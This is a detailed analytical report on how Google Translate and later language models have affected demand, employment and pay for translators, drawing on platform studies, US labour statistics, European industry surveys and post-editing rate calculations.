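Google's system had no detectable effect on demand for transcreation, the freer rewriting of advertisements and similar texts for another culture. ChatGPT reduced demand for both translation and transcreation, and by substantially more than Google's system did. An earlier version of the study, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, took its evidence on ChatGPT from question-and-answer forums, a weak basis for conclusions about translators. The published article uses data on actual translation jobs instead.

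This is the most direct evidence so far on what language models added to the effects of older machine translation. Freelancers on the platform were already losing routine jobs in 2016 and 2017, so some of the decline since 2022 might have happened even if only Google Translate had improved. The loss of transcreation work is harder to explain that way. Moving into creative work because machines could not do it was a sensible choice in 2017, but it protected freelancers much less five years later. Transcreation jobs on the platform may more often be slogans for small online shops than campaigns for large companies such as car makers, which may still be hiring.

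### The evidence up to 2026

Most platform studies stop in 2023, when many clients were still trying out ChatGPT. But in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. Everyone in the sample had started at least one contract in 2022.

The researchers gave each of 102 job types an exposure score instead of choosing one comparison group. The score was the share of a job's tasks that could be done in half the time or less with a language model, without loss of quality. Translation had the highest score, 0.8. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work. In the last four quarters of the data the gap was 9.6%, so demand was still weakening more than three years after the release.

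Siddiq and Zhang do not report translation separately. Their 7.0% figure comes from a straight line fitted through all the job types, and is the line's value at the top score, where translation lies. Most freelancers in the sample have much lower scores, with an average of about 0.25, and they largely determine the line's slope. Translators could therefore have lost considerably more than 7% without changing the slope much. Language tutoring and interpretation also have the top score.

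The figure may be too low for translators. The scores measure exposure to language models only, so graphic design counts as completely unexposed, although other research found that image generators cut demand for it. Part of the comparison group was therefore also losing work to AI. The sample also includes only profiles that were visible in March 2026, so it misses translators who closed their accounts, although those who stopped getting work but left their profiles up are counted as having no contracts.

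Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied what clients look for. They trained a model to predict each freelancer's number of contracts from their profile text, education and work history, past ratings, and posted hourly rate, then calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of everything except price fell by 7.8% after ChatGPT, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. They interpret this as commoditisation, meaning that clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose by price.

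This reading is plausible, but the evidence from profiles is weaker than it looks, because a profile also shows the freelancer's occupation. If clients simply want fewer translators, translation experience on a profile starts to predict less work, and the calculation counts that as a decline in the value of experience. The rise in the importance of price is more informative, because an hourly rate reveals little about a freelancer's occupation.

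A separate test avoids most of this problem by comparing freelancers within the exposed work. Before ChatGPT, people with strong profiles got far more contracts than people with weak ones. That gap narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by about 10% in the last four quarters. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, by about 8% in the same four quarters. But when the researchers shuffled the exposure scores at random among the job types, 17% of the shuffles produced a change in the profile gap at least as large, and 12% produced a shift towards cheaper freelancers at least as large. Only 0.5% produced both.

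For a translator on Upwork, this suggests that a degree and a long list of five-star reviews bring in less extra work than they did in 2021. It does not show that translators cut their prices, because Siddiq and Zhang saw each posted rate only once, in March 2026, and had to assume that freelancers' rates had stayed in roughly the same order throughout.

### Freelancers who change field

A translator who loses platform work can bid for other kinds of jobs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used data on all bids, successful or not, on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. Freelancers in general shifted towards programming after the release of ChatGPT, which can write code for people who never learned how. Those who had mostly bid for jobs exposed to AI shifted more. Programming jobs also paid more, averaging about $345, compared with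 about $239 for other jobs.

The people who moved did benefit financially, but most of the shift came from freelancers who already had better ratings and earned more per bid. They might have done well in any new field, so their gains are a poor guide to what an average translator could expect. Liu and colleagues also found that demand for programming was falling, so the newcomers were joining a more crowded market. The researchers did not single out translators, and the move may not be equally easy for someone who writes marketing copy and someone who translates patents.

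### Why the estimates differ

The table sets out the main results. A range for Google's system appears because the study produced several estimates.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz and colleagues, 2016–17 | Regular translation jobs after Google's neural system | Other language pairs | −13% to −20% |
| Qiao and colleagues, to October 2023 | Translation jobs per freelancer | Construction designers | −9.0% |
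| Qiao and colleagues, to October 2023 | Translation earnings per freelancer | Construction designers | −29.7% |
| Siddiq and Zhang, to March 2026 | Contracts per freelancer in the most exposed work | Unexposed work | −7.0% |
| Siddiq and Zhang, last four quarters | Contracts per freelancer in the most exposed work | Unexposed work | −9.6% |

Yilmaz and colleagues compared Google Translate and ChatGPT on the same platform and found that ChatGPT did more damage, so these numbers should not be taken to show the reverse. Siddiq and Zhang also added one to every count before taking logarithms. Freelancers in their sample averaged 2.17 contracts a quarter, so a 7% fall in 3.17, the average plus one, is a fall of about 10% in actual contracts. Qiao's 9% corresponds to something like 30%, so the two results are further apart than they look. The gap is unsurprising because one study isolates translators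 and the other fits a line through the whole platform.

Other studies combine translation with writing. In a two-year project, Teutloff and colleagues analysed millions of data points from a freelance platform around the release of ChatGPT (University of Oxford, 2025). In a review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, including Teutloff, put the fall in demand on freelance platforms at 20–50% for replaceable skills such as writing and translation. They also cite Hui and colleagues, who found only 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower earnings in writing-related services on Upwork. Demirci and colleagues, by contrast, found 30% fewer advertised writing jobs.

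The estimates vary partly because the studies measure different things. An advertised job disappears as soon as a client decides to use a chatbot, but an established freelancer may keep regular clients and lose only the occasional new one. The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Demirci and colleagues compared exposed work with jobs that involve more manual effort and found that advertisements for software and web development fell by 21%, whereas Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained. But the studies that examine translation separately agree on the direction of the effect.

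These percentages cannot be generalised to all translators. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that freelance platforms cover only a small part of the labour market and consist largely of short individual contracts. Clients with a single small job and no regular translator are probably the first to try a chatbot, so platform data may overstate early losses elsewhere. Most of the translators Qiao and colleagues followed could not have lived on their platform income even before ChatGPT. A freelancer who translates pump manuals for three agencies and a few direct clients may never have bid for a job on Upwork.

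## Employment and wages in official statistics

Official statistics include translators that platform studies miss, such as employees and freelancers who have never bid for a job online. They also go back decades, so they show how the profession was doing before ChatGPT. But they are much less detailed, and can count the people in an occupation without recording what they translated or how much work they turned down because it paid too little.

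### American jobs and pay in 2025

The most detailed figures come from the US. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, *Interpreters and Translators*, puts the number of jobs in 2025 at 73,900, with 28% held by self-employed people. Employees earned a median of $60,170 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 across all occupations. The lowest-paid tenth earned under $37,070 and the highest-paid tenth over $103,660. Median pay was highest in government, at $74,320, compared with $60,850 in professional, scientific and technical services, which includes translation agencies.

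The pay figures leave out the self-employed, so a translator who lives entirely on freelance work does not appear in them.

Estimates of the number of translators also vary by source. The Bureau's survey of employers found 53,360 employees in 2024, according to *Interpreters and Translators* on workxyz, a website that republishes the data. The Bureau's total for that year, which includes the self-employed, was 75,300 jobs, according to a college guide's *Interpreters and Translators*. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* reports 82,682 people with an average salary of $47,046, based on a survey of households. The household survey's margins of error are roughly 3,700 for men and 6,000 for women, or about 7,000 combined, so the country could lose 5,000 translators in a year without the survey clearly showing it.

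### Google Translate and the slowdown after 2010

Salaried employment grew about 9.5% a year between 2004 and 2011, from 25,410 employees in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* to 47,950 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Over the next ten years, growth slowed to less than 1% a year, and the Bureau's count reached 52,170.

Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010, at about the time growth slowed. A national total can't show that one caused the other, because the United States was also coming out of a deep recession. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore compared 695 local US labour markets. If Google Translate took work from translators, their jobs should have grown more slowly where people used it most. The researchers estimated use from how often people in each area searched for Google Translate, and compared this with local data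 on translators' employment and pay.

They did find slower growth in those places. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, puts the estimate at 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment for each 1% increase in the use of machine translation. In an essay on the results, Frey estimates that about 28,000 translator jobs were not created between 2010 and 2023 as a result. A summary of the column by Frey and Llanos-Paredes describes a decline in employment, but the national number of translators rose over the period, by less than it otherwise would have.

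The estimated loss of 28,000 jobs is large. The Bureau counted 58,400 jobs in 2010 and 78,300 in 2023, an increase of 34%. With another 28,000, the increase would have been 82%. That is still slower than the growth of the 2000s, so the estimate is not absurd. However, it is based on local comparisons, and the national loss is smaller than 28,000 if much of the work moved between places. For example, if an agency in Chicago loses a client to a freelancer in a small town where few people use Google Translate, the comparison shows a loss in one place and a gain in the other, although the country has as many translators as before.

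Areas where people use Google Translate heavily also differ from others in other ways. In a city that attracts many immigrants, people probably search for it more often and courts and hospitals probably hire more interpreters, which would hide part of the damage to employment. To deal with such problems, Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable. This method involves finding a factor that raised the use of Google Translate in some areas but had no other connection with translators' jobs, then using only the part of the variation in use that this factor explains.

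In an invented example, a phone company might happen to upgrade its network in some cities a year before others. If translators' jobs then grew more slowly in the cities upgraded first, immigration would be an unlikely explanation. The method fails if the upgrade also affected translators in some other way, such as by making it easier for local companies to hire freelancers abroad. Researchers can argue that it didn't, but they can't prove it.

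The instrumental variable analysis and a series of placebo tests supported the first result. In a placebo test, researchers repeat an analysis where they expect no effect, to check that their method doesn't find one.

Bureau Works, a company that sells translation software, objects that searches for Google Translate come from casual users, not corporate buyers. This is fair, but if casual searches only add noise, they should make the estimated effect too small and would not normally create a false one. The company also points out that American clients can now hire translators anywhere in the world, so jobs may have moved abroad. That could account for some of the national slowdown, but it would explain the local pattern only if jobs moved abroad faster from the areas that used Google Translate more.

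The results on pay are less clear. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), translators' wages dipped at first and later recovered. Wages can recover because demand came back, but also because the worst-paid translators left. If five translators earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, their median wage is $50,000. If the two lowest-paid leave, the median rises to $60,000 even though nobody has had a raise.

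Llanos-Paredes and Frey also looked at job advertisements across occupations. Where people used Google Translate more, employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German grew more slowly. The effect was milder in IT and engineering, which Frey takes as a sign that technical jobs still involve conversations too subtle for software. An employer who no longer looks for a German speaker to handle German letters may also have stopped sending them to a translation agency. Bilingual office jobs are an obvious alternative for translators who are short of work, but demand for the language skills those jobs require was growing more slowly too.

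The data end in 2023, so language models could have affected at most one of the thirteen years. If the estimate is right, older machine translation therefore accounts for nearly all of the 28,000 missing jobs. This agrees with the fall in routine platform jobs that Yilmaz and colleagues found after Google switched to neural translation.

### A smaller share of American employment

The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) puts interpreters' and translators' share of US employment almost 20% below its peak. According to the newsletter, the number of translators almost stopped growing around 2010, and their pay began to fall relative to the average. In the last five years the number of translators has fallen markedly, which the newspaper links to newer AI.

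The second turning point is harder to find in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which, like the newspaper's data, covers only employees. The table adds figures from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* to the counts above.

| May of | Employees | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,410 | $33,860 |
| 2011 | 47,950 | $44,160 |
| 2021 | 52,170 | $49,110 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | $57,090 |
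| 2024 | 53,360 | $59,440 |

The number of employees barely changed between 2021 and 2024. The 2023 count has a standard error of 2.7%, or about 1,400 people, so the small changes in the last three rows could be chance. If the Financial Times used this survey, most of the fall in numbers must have come before May 2021, during the pandemic and more than a year before ChatGPT. Translators' share of total employment would have kept falling afterwards because other employers were hiring again. If total employment grows by 10% and the number of translators stays the same, their share drops by 9%.

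The newspaper also found that typical wages for translators are now, for the first time, consistently below the average for the whole economy. This is consistent with the Bureau's finding that the median wage for translators is 18% above the median for all occupations, because the two comparisons use different averages. A small number of very high salaries raises the mean for the whole economy to $69,770, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The mean for interpreters and translators is about 5% lower, at $66,360, according to the pay website Wagedex, which uses data from the same survey. The median wage for translators is also below the mean for the whole economy.

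The gap between translators' median wage and the national median has been shrinking. Translators' median was 25% higher in 2016, according to figures the industry news site Slator published at the time. It was 20% higher in 2024 and 18% higher in 2025.

### What the figures leave out

All of these series combine interpreters with translators, although demand for the two has diverged. If employers with 30,000 interpreters and 20,000 translators hired 10% more interpreters and laid off 15% of the translators, the total would still be 50,000. The Bureau's table could therefore show no change despite a loss of that size among translators. The Bureau expects demand to grow for sign language interpreters, who do no written translation.

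Self-employed translators can lose most of their income without any change in the number of translators counted as employed. A freelancer whose work has fallen from forty hours a week in 2022 to fifteen now still counts as one job. Part-time work has always been common in the occupation, so the shorter hours don't look unusual either. If the same freelancer takes a position in a school, the statistics record one more teacher and one fewer translator, but no table links the two changes. Annual totals show only the net effect of people entering and leaving the occupation, so they can stay the same for years while beginners replace experienced translators.

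Sudden changes also appear slowly in the survey of employers, because each year's estimate draws on about three years of responses. A sharp drop in 2023 would show up as a gradual decline over several editions.

### Projections for the next ten years

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. It projected that employment of interpreters and translators would grow 42% in the decade from 2010, and as recently as the edition with 2021 pay data it projected 20% growth, according to CollegeGrad's *Interpreters and Translators*.

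| Decade | Jobs at the start | Projected growth | Projected jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–20 | 58,400 | 42% | 83,000 |
| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 18% | 80,300 |
| 2021–31 | 69,400 | 20% | about 83,000 |
| 2023–33 | 78,300 | 2% | 80,100 |
| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 2% | 76,600 |
| 2025–35 | 73,900 | 2% | 75,400 |

Employment fell far short of the Bureau's 2010 projection by the end of the projection period, and three years later it was still below 79,000. The more recent editions project 2% growth, but each starts from a lower number than the one before, and the Bureau now expects fewer jobs in 2035 than it counted in 2023.

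The same statistics looked more encouraging in June 2024, when Michigan Public (2024) reported that jobs for interpreters and translators appeared to be growing despite AI and cited a growth projection of about 4%. That was a reasonable summary of the data then available, which dated from before most companies had tried a language model.

The Bureau expects about 6,000 openings a year, mostly from people leaving, with only about 150 being additional jobs. That is down from the 7,500 a year that Slator reported from the April 2025 edition.

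A projection of 2% should not reassure translators much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at about the same pace as in the past, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Staff depart from that assumption only where they have convincing evidence, and then conservatively. The Bureau says that the result is not a forecast. It also publishes categories of exposure to AI, but the theoretical studies behind them cover AI's capabilities only up to mid-2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

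The Bureau's reason for expecting any growth is also partly out of date. Its current profile still says, as the 2025 edition did, that in most cases "computers cannot yet produce work comparable to what human translators do". That may be true of contracts and patient leaflets, but after the results of the 2025 WMT contest it no longer holds in general.

### Europe and China

Europe's standard classification of businesses has one code for both translation and interpretation. Volkova (2025), in *Europe's Language Services in Decline*, used that code and its national equivalents to add up company records from more than thirty countries. The tally was published for HitHorizons, a company that sells business data, not by a statistical office. It excludes Germany, Austria and all sole proprietors, and therefore most freelancers.

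Between 2022 and 2024, the companies' combined revenue fell by 11%, from €6.30 billion to €5.62 billion. The number of employees fell by 5%, from 86,965 to 83,009. The number of companies rose by 1%.

The decline is less certain than it appears from these totals, because all of it comes from the thirty largest companies. Their revenue fell by 37% and their staff by 44%, while everyone else's revenue grew by 7% and staff by 3%. Yet the three large companies that Volkova lists individually all maintained or increased their revenue. The top thirty in 2024 may not be the same companies as in 2022. If a few of the largest merged, filed late or registered under another activity, their revenue would drop out of the total even though their translators were still working. Inflation over those two years probably cancelled out the smaller companies' 7% revenue growth.

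China's figures also come from outside the statistical office. 樊 reported that Peng Tianyang, citing the Translators Association's 2026 report, put the number of people working in translation at about 6.87 million, growing by 0.9% a year. Combined with the fall in output in 2025, this growth is only weak evidence that average earnings fell. The output figure is incomplete, and the workforce total is more than ninety times the American one, so it must include many people who translate only as part of another job.

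### Language models or the earlier trend?

The number of interpreters and translators employed in the United States grew by about 0.8% a year between 2011 and 2021 and at about the same rate between 2021 and 2024, continuing the slow growth that began with Google Translate. If language models had greatly reduced demand for salaried translators, this number should have fallen after 2022, although it also includes interpreters.

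According to Wagedex, translators' median pay rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, while the typical occupation's rose by 24.5%. Translators fell behind mainly in the first two years, when their median dropped from $51,830 to $49,110. From 2021 to 2025 it rose by 22.5%, so translators have at least kept up with the typical occupation since 2021, unless pay in that occupation hardly changed between 2019 and 2021. The largest rise, 9%, came in the year to May 2022, as Slator reported, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In the latest year, translators' median rose by only 1.2%, compared with 3.0% for all occupations. This is consistent with falling demand, but a single year is too little to establish it.

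Self-employed people are the most likely to show an early effect, since clients can stop sending them work without laying anyone off. In the Bureau's figures, they held 32% of 78,300 jobs in 2023, or about 25,100, and about 20,700 jobs in 2025. The loss of some 4,400 accounts for nearly all of the occupation's decline over those two years, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. It is also consistent with the drop of almost 50% in new translation projects on large online marketplaces that the Financial Times cites for the two years after ChatGPT's release.

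The fall in self-employment after 2023 is the best sign of a break in the official data, though it depends heavily on the starting year. Subtracting employees from the total for 2021 leaves only about 17,000 self-employed people, fewer than in 2025. Their number rose by roughly half between 2021 and 2023, then lost about half of that gain by 2025. Some of the rise was probably a recovery from the pandemic, when courts, conferences and clinics needed fewer interpreters. Sampling error may explain part of both the rise and the fall, because a group this small is hard to measure.

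Schools and colleges had 18% of interpreter and translator jobs in 2023 and 15% in 2025, a loss of around 3,000 jobs. Many of the people they employ interpret for deaf pupils or at meetings with parents, so tight school budgets are a likelier cause than chatbots. Professional, scientific and technical services, which include translation agencies, gained about 1,800 jobs over the same period. The rest of government kept its share of 5%, so there is little sign of large cuts to its own staff by 2025, though public bodies can also save money by cancelling contracts with agencies. The Bureau counts translators and interpreters under one occupational code. A separate count of translators would help to distinguish the effects of school budgets from those of chatbots, because cuts in school interpreting would not affect it.

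## Post-editing and the fall in rates

The American wage figures cover only employees. A freelancer's income depends on how many words clients send and how much they pay per word. Most of the evidence on prices comes from surveys. In Belgium, agencies paid about as much per word for translation in 2024 as they had in 2018. But they paid roughly 40% less for post-editing, which makes up a growing share of European agencies' business. A freelancer's average pay per word can therefore fall even if no agency changes its rates.

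### How a post-editing price is set

The agency usually sets the price of a post-editing job, most often as a reduced rate per word. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, asked freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland about their prices. The Belgian respondents described post-editing for 79 agencies, 63 of which paid by the number of words in the original text. Both sides then know the total before the work starts, which suits an agency that has already quoted its client a fixed price.

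Freelancers would rather charge by the hour. Of 81 Belgian respondents, 59 considered this the best way to price post-editing, mainly because it accounts for the quality of the draft. Only 9 of the 79 agencies paid by the hour. An hourly fee moves the risk of a bad draft from the translator to the agency. Someone still has to estimate the hours in advance, and the agency may underestimate them. A fast translator also earns less than a slow one for the same text unless she charges more per hour.

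A third method is to pay translators according to how much of the draft they change. Software calculates the edit distance between the draft and the finished translation, which is roughly the number of insertions, deletions and replacements. In a hypothetical scheme, an agency pays 30% of the full rate for sentences the translator leaves alone, 60% for lightly edited ones and 100% for rewritten ones. A translator who spends ten minutes confirming that a drug dose is correct, and changes nothing, gets the lowest rate for that sentence. She also doesn't know what the job pays until she has finished it.

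In a focus group summarised by Girletti and Lefer, representatives of eight British language companies considered hourly pay and edit distance the least useful pricing methods, though they admitted that word rates had pitfalls for freelancers. Some translators, such as the French consultant Gaële Gagné, argue for a price per project that reflects what the text is worth to the client. Hardly anyone in the two countries worked that way, and only 3 of the 81 Belgians preferred it for post-editing.

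Agencies often apply translation memory discounts on top of the reduced rate. In Belgium, 81% of them did so for post-editing. At €0.06 a word, a 10,000-word job would pay €600, but it pays only €480 if the agency pays nothing for 2,000 words that match earlier translations. The translator probably still has to read those 2,000 words to make the rest fit.

A poor draft automatically raises the price under an hourly fee or an edit-distance scheme, but under a word rate the translator has to refuse the job, ask for more money or do the extra work for free. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), Girletti and Lefer's report on the Belgian results, describes complaints about drafts that needed extensive reworking, often with no warning or change in the rate. A translator who discovers the problem halfway through a job, with the deadline approaching, is in a weak position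 to renegotiate.

### What a discount does to a day's pay

A translator who charges €0.10 a word and translates 2,500 words a day earns €250 a day. If an agency offers her post-editing at €0.06 a word, she has to edit about 4,170 words a day, or 67% more, to earn the same amount. If she is only 30% faster with a draft, she edits 3,250 words and earns €195. If the draft is so poor that it saves her no time, she earns €150.

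In general, a discount of *d* requires a speed gain of *d*/(1 − *d*), which rises faster than the discount itself.

| Discount | Rate per word | Words a day to earn €250 | Speed gain needed | Daily pay if 30% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €0.08 | 3,125 | 25% | €260 |
| 30% | €0.07 | 3,571 | 43% | €228 |
| 40% | €0.06 | 4,167 | 67% | €195 |
| 50% | €0.05 | 5,000 | 100% | €163 |
| 60% | €0.04 | 6,250 | 150% | €130 |

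A translator who works 30% faster saves only about 23% of her time. An agency that therefore cuts her per-word rate by 30% has confused speed with time saved, and she earns about 9% less per hour than before.

She also needs her clients to send her 4,170 words a day, two-thirds more than before, but language companies' orders have been falling. If they have only 2,500 words for her, she earns €150 and has no work for the afternoon.

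### How much time a draft saves

The speed gain from post-editing depends on how long it takes to check a correct paragraph and how many paragraphs are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a paragraph takes half as long as translating it, and that checking and repairing one with a major error takes as long as translating it from scratch. These times are invented, but Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere provide realistic error rates. In one strong system's output, they found major errors in 37% of German paragraphs and just under 12% of Italian ones.

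With those numbers, the translator into Italian works about 79% faster than without a draft, and the translator into German about 46% faster. At €0.06 a word, the first earns €268 a day and the second €219. The 40% discount therefore slightly raises the first translator's income and lowers the second's by about an eighth.

The time needed for checking also limits the gain, however good the software becomes. If carefully checking a text against the original takes 70% as long as translating it, even a flawless draft makes the translator only 43% faster. A 40% discount would then always lower her hourly earnings. This could easily happen with contracts or dosage instructions, where errors in fluent text are dangerous and hard to spot. Product descriptions are more likely to justify the discount, because they follow a pattern and small errors in them do little harm.

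These calculations ignore minor errors, which also take time to fix, and assume that the translator doesn't do extra research. Girletti took measurements at the in-house language services of Swiss companies and found that post-editing took more time than revising a human translation, so a client who makes the common assumption that both take the same time will probably budget too few hours for post-editing.

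### Rates in Belgium and Switzerland

Girletti and Lefer collected 176 usable responses in Belgium between June and August 2024 and 194 in Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025. They also ran the survey in France and published those results separately. For each service, respondents could describe up to three direct clients and three agencies, giving the price and how satisfied they were with it. They were recruited through the national translators' associations and social media, and about two-thirds belonged to an association. Members tend to charge more than non-members, so rates across the profession may be somewhat lower than those reported.

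The table gives median rates in euros, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Service | Belgium, direct clients | Belgium, agencies | Switzerland, direct clients | Switzerland, Swiss agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, per word | €0.12 (98) | €0.09 (90) | €0.25 (21) | €0.16 (15) |
| Revision, per word | €0.02 (15) | €0.03 (31) | – | – |
| Revision, per hour | €45 (38) | €36 (38) | €94 (76) | €63 (23) |
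| Post-editing, per word | €0.05 (7) | €0.05 (40) | €0.11 (2) | €0.10 (6) |
| Post-editing, per hour | – | €30 (7) | €98 (25) | €50 (6) |

Belgian agencies' post-editing rates ranged from €0.04 to €0.10 a word. The average was €0.06, compared with €0.10 for translation. The median rates were €0.05 for post-editing and €0.09 for translation, so a translator has to post-edit 80% faster than they translate to earn the same per hour.

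The per-word rates for post-editing in Switzerland come from too few people to be very informative, but there is more data on hourly rates. Swiss freelancers charged direct clients roughly 90 Swiss francs an hour for post-editing, about the same as for revision. They could charge this partly because they depend less on agencies than Belgian freelancers do. Among freelancers who offered translation, 41% worked with agencies in Switzerland, compared with 78% in Belgium. Most Swiss post-editors did this work for direct clients, while in Belgium 80% of post-editors worked for agencies and 16% for direct clients.

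Satisfaction follows the same pattern. In Belgium, 38% of respondents were satisfied with their overall income and 49% were dissatisfied, while in Switzerland 60% were satisfied and 27% were dissatisfied. The Swiss respondents were more experienced, with a median of 22 years in the profession against 15, and some less successful colleagues may have left the profession before the survey. Swiss freelancers also have high living costs, so the gap in rates overstates how much better off they are.

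In the Belgian report, 67% of translators were satisfied with their income from translating for direct clients, but only 33% were satisfied with their income from translating for agencies. The figures for revision were 64% and 40%. Only 21% were satisfied with their income from post-editing for agencies, the lowest result in the survey. About half of the Belgian translators didn't offer post-editing. Some had enough other work, while others found post-editing boring, badly paid or harmful to the profession.

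Some of that dissatisfaction may be with the task more than the money, since people who dislike post-editing are likely to want more for doing it. But respondents were mostly content to be paid by the word for translation, and in their comments they complained far more about the level of their rates than about how clients calculated them. Hourly pay would therefore probably not satisfy Belgian post-editors if the rate stayed at €30 an hour.

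Girletti and Lefer compared their results with a 2018 survey by the Belgian translators' association. Agencies' average rates per word stayed at around €0.10 for translation and €0.03 for revision. Direct clients' rates fell from €0.13 to €0.12 for translation and from €0.05 to €0.03 for revision. These changes are uncertain because the two surveys reached different people, only 15 respondents in 2024 gave a word rate for revising for direct clients, and with rates this low, rounding to the nearest cent can exaggerate or hide a small change.

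Inflation made the loss larger. If consumer prices rose by 20% between the two surveys, €0.10 in 2024 bought what €0.083 did in 2018. In real terms, a translator whose agency rate never changed would have earned 17% less per word, and rates for direct clients would have fallen by 23%. The 20% figure is not a high assumption after the price surge of 2022.

Girletti and Lefer find it ironic that agencies' rates held up better than direct clients' rates, since freelancers want more direct clients and blame agencies for low rates. But this comparison looks at translation and post-editing separately, and agencies can cut their costs without lowering either rate by sending out more work as post-editing. Belgian translators who offered post-editing and estimated its share of their workload put it at 27% on average. If that is also its share of the words they handle, a translator who gets €0.10 a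 word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing earns an average of about €0.089 a word, 11% less than if she only translated.

### European prices since 2023

ELIS Research asks about prices every year, but mostly only whether they have risen or fallen. It subtracts the percentage of respondents who saw a fall from the percentage who saw a rise to get a net balance. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024* (2024) was the first edition to report a negative balance for freelancers. The 919 freelancers who responded were describing 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

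The survey does not show that most freelancers' prices fell, although the report says a majority reported lower prices and Girletti and Lefer repeat this. The balance was only −2%, which is what it would be if 30% of freelancers had reported a fall, 28% a rise and 42% no change. The survey does show that the increases many had expected for 2023 did not happen, in a period of high inflation. In another 2024 survey, by the European Language Council, about 70% of some 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, reported stable or rising rates. The two results are compatible and suggest that in 2023 a substantial minority faced cuts while many others' prices stayed the same.

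Agencies' selling prices were just as mixed. In seven countries, at least ten agencies reported an average price per word. Since the previous edition, that average had risen in Britain, France and Italy, fallen in Belgium, Germany and Spain, and stayed the same in Portugal.

The decline in rates became clearer in 2024, according to the 2025 edition of ELIS Research's survey. Freelancers expected prices to fall further in 2025, while agencies expected them to stay fairly stable, including the prices they paid freelancers. The number of freelancers who responded had fallen by 29%, to 654. If translators who quit because of low rates also stopped answering the survey, the real decline was worse than the reported one.

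In the 2024 edition, freelancers on balance reported lower prices for 2023, but agencies on balance said they were paying freelancers more. ELIS Research suspected the accounts differed because large agencies had used their buying power to push rates down while small ones had to pay more, but it found no such difference in its data.

A change in the mix of work could explain at least part of the contradiction. Suppose an agency raises its translation rate from €0.10 to €0.102 a word and its post-editing rate from €0.06 to €0.061. If a freelancer's work for that agency goes from all translation to half translation and half post-editing, her average rate drops from €0.10 to about €0.08. The agency can truthfully report that it pays more, even though she reports that her prices fell by almost a fifth. This fits the agencies' accounts of their business in the 2025 edition, where post-editing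 made up 27% of their revenue, seven percentage points more than a year earlier. Since post-editing is cheaper per word, its share of the words must be larger. Translation by humans also gained five points, though, so post-editing was not simply replacing it at these companies.

There is less evidence about prices in 2026. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a conference presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), lists falling rates among the threats from AI that the institute's members saw in January. The passages it quotes from that year's ELIS report describe widespread concern and translators moving into other services, but give no sign that prices had recovered.

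### Real savings or bargaining power?

Agencies defend the discount by saying that a draft saves time. Their clients know this too and expect to pay less. In the 2025 survey, half of the agencies said AI had hurt their business, either because clients outsourced less or because post-editing prices were under pressure. Girletti and Lefer accept that this pressure limits what agencies can pay. Agencies in Italy, for example, reported on balance that their selling prices had fallen in 2024 while the prices they paid had risen. Agencies in Britain reported that both had risen.

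Translators reply that agencies overestimate the saving and that freelancers cannot refuse. The Belgian respondents described agency rates as non-negotiable and the market as a race to the bottom, and some accused agencies of taking a large share of the price while adding little. ELIS Research found that freelancers had a much harder time negotiating with agencies, especially large ones, than with direct clients. The agencies' reported gross margins also stayed stable, which makes it less likely that they absorbed much of the price pressure.

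Both sides can be right, because bargaining power, rather than the time saved, determines the discount. If a draft saves 40% of the time, a translator can accept a 40% discount and still earn the same per hour, but the whole saving goes to the agency or its client. With a 20% discount, she keeps part of the saving. If the draft saves only 23% of the time, a 40% discount reduces her hourly earnings to the buyer's benefit.

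Hourly rates can help test whether bargaining power matters, because a translator who works faster already bills fewer hours. If time savings were the only reason for lower post-editing rates, agencies would pay about as much per hour for post-editing as for other work. Belgian agencies paid an average of €33 an hour for post-editing, 13% less than the €38 they paid for revision, although both tasks involve correcting an existing translation. Only seven people gave an hourly rate for post-editing, so the evidence is weak, but it supports the translators' view. The Swiss direct clients who paid the same for both tasks show that post-editing need not pay less per hour.

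If discounts reflected real savings, they should also vary with the quality of the drafts. In the Belgian report, average post-editing rates were 40% to 44% below translation rates in all four of the most common language combinations, which looks more like a customary discount than one based on measured savings. But the samples are small and the rates are in whole cents, which could hide real differences of several percentage points. Individual rates also varied widely within a language pair, from €0.04 to €0.10 for Dutch into French, and some of that variation may reflect the quality of the drafts. A flat discount could also be fair on average to a translator who gets many jobs with drafts of varying quality, if the average saving is large enough.

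Even if the savings are real, translators may not keep them for long. Yukari Asano (2026), a Japanese freelancer, responds in the blog post *AIを使って安く大量に訳す* to the advice that translators should survive by using AI to handle large volumes at low rates. Asano concedes that, in the short term, someone who goes from 2,500 to 5,000 words a day earns more even if the rate drops by 30%. At a starting rate of €0.10 a word, for instance, daily pay would rise from €250 to €350.

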